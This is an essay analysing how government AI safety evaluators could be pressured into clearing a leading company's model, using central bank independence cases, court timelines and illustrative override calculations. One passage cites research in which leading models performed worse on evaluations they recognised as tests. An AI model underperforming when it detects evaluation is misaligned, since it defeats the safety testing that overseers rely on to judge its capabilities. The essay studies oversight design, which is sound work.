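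The White House accord relies on private evaluators. Each company commits to maintaining internal controls, working with an external auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee that receives the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

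AI developers can limit private evaluators' access or stop working with them, as the Associated Press points out. Private evaluators therefore depend on the developer instead of the president. This helps if the government and the developer want different findings, for example if the government wants to punish a company with a false finding of danger. It helps much less if the government backs the company as a national champion, because both then want the model cleared.

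State audit laws, such as those of California and Illinois, could improve on this, but how much depends on who chooses the auditor, who sees the report and what happens after a bad result. One advantage is that the president can't dismiss state officials, though he can attack the laws themselves. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

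The federal government can also pressure the developers. Shortly before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Anthropic sued and the case was still unresolved in June. Trump's June executive order lets officials help choose which partners get early access to new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that the government could use its discretion against companies it is fighting with.

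A developer that needs government contracts, export licences or goodwill has a reason to hire auditors whom officials like. No official has to ask for this, and an evaluator known for awkward findings may never learn why the developer chose someone else.

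## What the cases predict for an evaluator ordered to clear a national champion

Suppose a government safety evaluator finds that the newest model from the country's leading AI company has crossed the evaluator's threshold for helping with cyberattacks. By law, the company then cannot release the model until the evaluator clears it. A competitor is about to release an equally capable model, and the executive branch wants the clearance within three weeks. The president may dismiss the head of the evaluator only for cause, and the courts are about as strong as American ones.

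These assumptions are generous, since the American and British evaluators can't stop a release and have no such protection. The law would fail them sooner than it fails the evaluator in this scenario.

### Orders, dismissals and inquiries

The executive could send the evaluator's head a written order to clear the model. Cristina Kirchner issued a similar order when she decreed that Argentina's central bank hand over part of its reserves, and its head, Redrado, didn't comply. A written order forces an official to choose publicly whether to obey and gives a judge something to suspend, so a careful government will telephone first and hold the order back, as India's did. A written order did not produce the decision by itself in any of the central bank cases. Such orders will therefore probably be rare.

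Dismissal is quicker. An unprotected head can expect to be treated like McEntarfer, who was fired from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) on the day of a bad jobs report. For a protected head, the nearest case is Cook, who is still in office. If the dismissal succeeds, the outcome depends on the successor, and the cases differ. Warsh voted to raise interest rates, while Redrado's successor released the reserves within about a month.

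Argentina is a closer parallel than the Fed, because an evaluator's new head can clear a model alone on the first day, whereas a Fed chair needs a majority of twelve voters. The chair can also blame the other voters, an excuse unavailable to an evaluator who decides alone. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, wrote that Trump seems to think a hostile board has constrained Warsh, according to The Straits Times. A hand-picked replacement would therefore probably clear the model, but this prediction deserves only moderate confidence, since the BLS kept publishing unfavorable numbers after McEntarfer left.

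A pretextual inquiry is too slow for a three-week deadline. In the second attempt to remove Cook, the planned hearing falls 131 days after the White House's letter. An inquiry helps the government sooner only if the official stops working while it runs, and evaluators are more exposed to this than central bankers. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) treats security clearances as essential for sensitive cyber and biological tests. The executive grants these clearances and can suspend them during an investigation, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court largely left such decisions to the executive. Without a clearance, the evaluator's head would keep the title and salary but could no longer read the results of those tests. This tactic does not appear in any of the central bank cases, so the prediction is based only on the law.

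### Going around the evaluator

The executive can also leave the head in office and give the decision to someone else. The US government has already moved towards this by giving the director of the National Security Agency the main judgement about cyber capabilities and having the evaluation centre's staff report informally to the White House.

The US government has also made such decisions by negotiation. Thomas recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal talks. It was restraining the companies in those cases, but a government that wanted to help a company could also negotiate informally, and no evaluator would have a formal finding to defend.

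The Fed is a weaker model for evaluators than it looks, because their work resembles its regulatory work more than its monetary policy. Like a bank supervisor, an evaluator judges particular companies on confidential information, whereas rate-setters make one public decision for everybody. Executive Order 14215, from February 2025, claims presidential oversight of the Fed's regulatory work but not of its monetary policy. Tarullo (2025), a former Fed governor, calls this split unworkable, because control over regulation would threaten monetary policy too. In the United States, moving the decision is probably the most likely of the open methods, because it has already begun.

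The government could also raise the threshold until the model no longer crosses it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance regimes, notes that the British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, and that the changes in scope were political decisions, not technical ones. Lula's ministers had a comparable power over Brazil's inflation target and didn't use it, probably because everyone would have noticed, whereas few voters would notice a change to a technical threshold for cyberattacks. The government could also offer a respectable reason for the change, because some changes will be justified, for instance if defences improve.

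Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would prevent this by never letting standards fall below a level already set. But that rule would also make a mistaken threshold permanent. A better rule would let the government lower a standard only for models that developers submit afterwards, so that the change can't clear a model that has already failed.

Cutting the evaluator's staff is too slow to win a particular clearance, but it can prevent the next finding, as the smaller samples at the BLS suggest, and nobody has to give a political reason for a budget cut. Withdrawing access to models works within days. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're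 American companies". Security could be the real motive, but a foreign evaluator would still see the models later.

### When the finding never appears

The executive may not need any of these methods if the evaluator anticipates what it wants. Burns moved towards easier money without an order or a threat of dismissal, and in Binder's data governments press central banks far more often than they change the law. An evaluator has many chances to be lenient, since its staff choose the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as success. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI evaluations, explained that older methods check only whether an AI agent, such as one booking a flight, reached the right final answer, and miss serious mistakes it made on the way. A nervous tester could choose an older method and defend it as established practice.

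Anticipatory compliance is probably the most common route, as Lohmann's model predicts. It is also the hardest to confirm, because a lenient test of a dangerous model produces the same report as a strict test of a safe one.

### Court dates and release dates

Judge Cobb heard two hours of argument the day after Cook sued, CBS News reports. The injunction still came 15 days after Cook's dismissal, and the Supreme Court ruled 308 days after the dismissal. The Fed could tolerate that pace because it sets interest rates only eight times a year.

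AI companies move faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports the institute's 2026 finding that the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

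| Interval | Days | Number of median leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cook's dismissal to the injunction | 15 | 0.3 |
| Median time at the top of the index | 49 | 1 |
| Lag of open-weight models | about 120 | 2.4 |
| Average lag of Chinese models | about 210 | 4.3 |
| Cook's dismissal to the Supreme Court's ruling | 308 | 6.3 |
| Cook's first dismissal to her planned hearing | 476 | 9.7 |

Epoch AI estimates that the top score rises by 14 points a year. That is about half a point in 15 days but nearly 12 points in 308 days, which is 1.5 times the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By a final ruling, the disputed model would be out of date, and anyone could probably download one of similar ability. The court could reinstate the head, but the decision she lost her job over would no longer matter much.

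Without an interim injunction, the evaluator's head is out of office from the first day. An acting head clears the model that week, and the company releases it.

An injunction on day 15 helps only if nothing irreversible has happened by then. Cook was lucky that Powell and the Board never carried out her dismissal and that no rate meeting fell within those 15 days. If an evaluator's head were dismissed, however, a deputy could sign the clearance on the second day, and the injunction would reinstate the head after the decision had been made.

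The law could close this gap by delaying the dismissal instead of speeding up the ruling. In 2026 the White House gave Cook 21 days to respond to the charge. If the law gave an evaluator's head the same period, kept them in office throughout it, and barred anyone else from clearing the model in that time, a judge as fast as Cobb would rule with six days to spare. This assumes that the judge would hear the case before the dismissal took effect and that officials would obey the court, which the police in Buenos Aires did only briefly.

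### How an evaluator differs from a central bank

Investors would do little to protect the evaluator, because no bond yield depends directly on a test result. Judges also wouldn't have to fear economic turmoil, which worried Justice Kavanaugh in Cook's case.

A wrong clearance may also do damage that a later decision can't repair. The Fed can reverse a bad rate cut at its next meeting, although the inflation may last longer. Whether a release is reversible depends on how the company makes the model available. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 after releasing it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Even switching a model off doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it. Irreversibility makes an override more harmful, but it doesn't make a government less likely to try one. It may make an attempt more likely, because a court can't take back what the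 government has gained.

The harm from a clearance is also less certain than the inflation from a large rate cut. A model that crossed a threshold might be on sale for years without contributing to any serious attack. The government would then say, perhaps rightly, that the evaluator had been too cautious.

Secrecy also works against the evaluator, because outsiders can't make an independent check like Cavallo's if the test is secret and they can't use the model. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, warns that a central body that evaluates general-purpose AI may become the only body able to judge its own evaluations.

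Posen argued that an independent central bank needs a group to defend it. An evaluator's most plausible defenders are rival developers, since few voters would notice if its finding that a model had crossed a threshold were suppressed. Thomas points out that enforcing a particular standard will always benefit some of these rivals. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US evaluation centre more money and support. But a rival whose own model will soon face the same test may prefer a lower standard to seeing a competitor fail.

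Competition with other countries makes an override more valuable, at least in the president's eyes. But the gap between the best American and Chinese models has not fallen below four months since 2023, and other American companies can keep releasing models while one waits. A three-week hold on a single model therefore does the country little harm, even if the company loses its lead. Competition is a stronger argument against a long stop for the whole industry.

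An evaluator has some advantages over a central banker. Two honest economists can disagree about the right interest rate, but anyone with the same model, tasks and settings can rerun a test. If the model broke into a simulated company network, the record of that run is hard to dismiss. A clean result is much less conclusive, since the testers may not have tried hard enough. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also cites research in which leading models performed worse on evaluations they recognised as such. A government that wants a clearance can therefore order another test and truthfully report that the model passed, without falsifying the first result.

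Leaks are also likely, since two former officials have already told the Associated Press about the centre's reporting line to the White House. Foreign evaluators might also find the same danger independently. Either kind of exposure could deter a government that expects it to come before the release. A leak a year after the release would mostly help historians and opposition candidates.

### The override inequality for an evaluator

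A government will override an independent body if it expects to gain more than it loses through courts, legislators, markets and voters. The table takes the earlier example of a central bank with strong courts and changes the numbers to fit an evaluator. As before, the numbers are invented and measure political value in arbitrary points.

| | Central bank | Evaluator, release on hold until a court acts | Evaluator, release before a court acts | Evaluator, release on hold but weak legal case |
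| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the override | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a court reverses it | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Loss if a court reverses it | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Expected legal cost | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Expected legislative cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected market cost | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected electoral cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total expected cost | 17 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
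| Does the government override? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the company releases the model before a court acts, the government keeps its whole gain and risks only the 5 points of embarrassment. The last column best matches the United States since *Slaughter*, because an evaluator with the power to stop releases might well lose in court.

The government faces no market penalty for overriding an evaluator, so it takes a higher chance of losing in court to deter it. With the release on hold, the government overrides the evaluator if it puts that chance below about 57%, compared with one in three for the central bank.

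Foreign rivalry matters most when the legal outcome is uncertain. Suppose the release is on hold and the government has a 60% chance of losing in court. If overriding the finding would gain the government 10 points but carries an expected loss of 10.5, it leaves the finding alone. If rivalry doubles the gain to 20, the loss from a court defeat rises from 15 points to 25, but the total expected loss rises only to 16.5, so the government overrides the finding.

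### Proposals that borrow from financial regulation

The proposal that copies the Fed most directly is AIpolis' *A civic framework for the age of AI*, a policy programme on a website. It proposes a commission to certify leading models before release, with its own income and seven members who serve staggered fourteen-year terms and can be removed only for cause. In the United States, the limit on removal would conflict with *Slaughter*, because a body that decides whether private companies may sell a product almost certainly exercises executive power.

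Peter Conti-Brown and Kevin Werbach, professors at the Wharton business school, prefer bank supervision as a model. Their article appeared in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a critical post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes their view that bank supervision offers "the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". Bank supervisors deal with a bank all year, so an AI supervisor working the same way could find a problem months before a planned release, when there is less pressure to clear the model. The blogger objects to yet another body of experts and considers Congress easier to influence than an agency. That is a fair point about accountability, but a national champion can influence Congress too.

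Industry leaders have favoured a body like FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, is funded by them and is supervised by a government agency. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for AI, in which independent technical experts would review models, and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his plan.

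Thomas's proposal is the most detailed. Because presidents can now dismiss the heads of nearly any agency, it relies on the private body's board for independence. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The developers would elect the industry members, and each new independent member would need the support of a majority of each group.

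Thomas's design would make dismissal very difficult, but it partly relocates the problem, as McCallum said of contracts with central bankers. A company could appeal the board's decision to the supervising agency, whose head the president can dismiss, so the government could still clear a national champion's model. But it would have to do so through a formal appeal, and a federal court could review the result, which is a real improvement on clearing the model by telephone.

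### What to copy, and what it would fail to stop

A board with staggered terms would keep a new head from clearing a model alone, as the Fed's committee kept Warsh from setting rates alone. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes such a board for an American AI regulator, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. Staggering fails if members leave early, as Kugler did at the Fed, or if they agree with the president. A board might also take longer to decide, which is a disadvantage when the finding is urgent.

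Cook's case is a good argument for requiring notice and a hearing before removal, especially if the threshold finding stays in force meanwhile. But the president can choose a panel that has already made up its mind, and the official's own institution may not help either. When asked at an October press conference whether he or the Fed would be involved in Cook's hearing, Warsh answered "not to my knowledge", the Los Angeles Times reports. Powell had at least declined to carry out her dismissal.

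The evaluator should also have its own income, which would protect it from the slow decline the BLS has suffered. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that sell computing power, with a minimum and a maximum set in the statute. This is better than charging developers directly, because no single developer could then threaten to withhold much of the money. However, a levy doesn't guarantee access to the models, and the evaluator can't test them without access.

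If the executive insists on clearing the model, Australia's central bank law offers a good procedure to follow. The government would have to publish its order and its reasons, along with the evaluator's objections. Technical details that would help attackers could stay secret, as long as the public learned which threshold the model had crossed. Without publication, the power to overrule the evaluator would become a private threat, like section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act. Even a strict duty to publish wouldn't help if the evaluator gave in before the government issued an order, and some presidents won't be embarrassed to publish one.

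Cavallo's work suggests having a second body repeat the tests. Of these measures, only this one does much to discourage anticipatory compliance, because a lenient evaluator would risk being publicly contradicted. The second body needs a legal right to test the model and should answer to someone else, perhaps a foreign government or a private board. If the two bodies disagree, the government will want to rely on the more convenient result, so the model should stay on hold until both have cleared it.

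That rule would delay more safe models than a single evaluator would. Suppose each body misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones (the numbers are invented). If their errors are independent, only 4% of dangerous models get past both, but nearly 10% of safe ones have to wait. More dangerous models will get through if both bodies use the same tests. A president who controls access, as the White House tried to do with the British institute, could also stop the second test altogether.

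### Should elected leaders decide?

All of this makes it harder for an elected president to get what he wants, and some people think that is wrong. Katz and Miran (2024) argued that independence without accountability protects the Fed from the consequences of its mistakes, and proposed shorter terms and dismissal at will. Miran joined the Fed's Board the following year. Notes on the Crises (2025), a newsletter, calls the case for insulating central banks from public preferences "a radical anti-democratic claim". Paul Tucker, who supports independent central banks, also writes in a Cato Institute essay that economic arguments alone can't justify them in a democracy.

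The Supreme Court majority made the constitutional version of this objection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). It reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power are accountable to voters only if he can dismiss them, and it cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

These are good arguments for letting the president decide whether to release the model, but not for letting him decide what the test found. Whether the country should risk releasing a model that can break into a hospital's computers to stay ahead of a rival is a political question, but the model's ability to do so doesn't depend on who won the election. A published override also answers Hamilton's concern, because voters would know whom to blame, which they wouldn't if the test report were quietly changed.

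*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a similar distinction. The safety board it proposes would resemble the five-member commission that regulates American nuclear reactors, and would have authority over technical safety but not strategy. The paper concedes that the two overlap in practice. The threshold involves a political choice about how much risk to accept, so legislators should set or at least approve it before anyone knows which company's model will cross it.

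This arrangement gives the president the final decision, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a single release could be catastrophic. Lohmann's model favours letting the government override the banker at a penalty, because a strict banker can do great harm in an emergency, and a mistaken evaluator can do harm too. But a later government can't recall a downloaded model the way it can bring down inflation. For such releases, an override should need more than one signature or take effect only after a delay. A delay is easier under American law, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court barred Congress from giving one chamber or committee a veto over executive decisions. A wait of 21 days would give a court as fast as Cobb's time to act and a second evaluator some time to report, and it would use less than half of the median model's time at the top.
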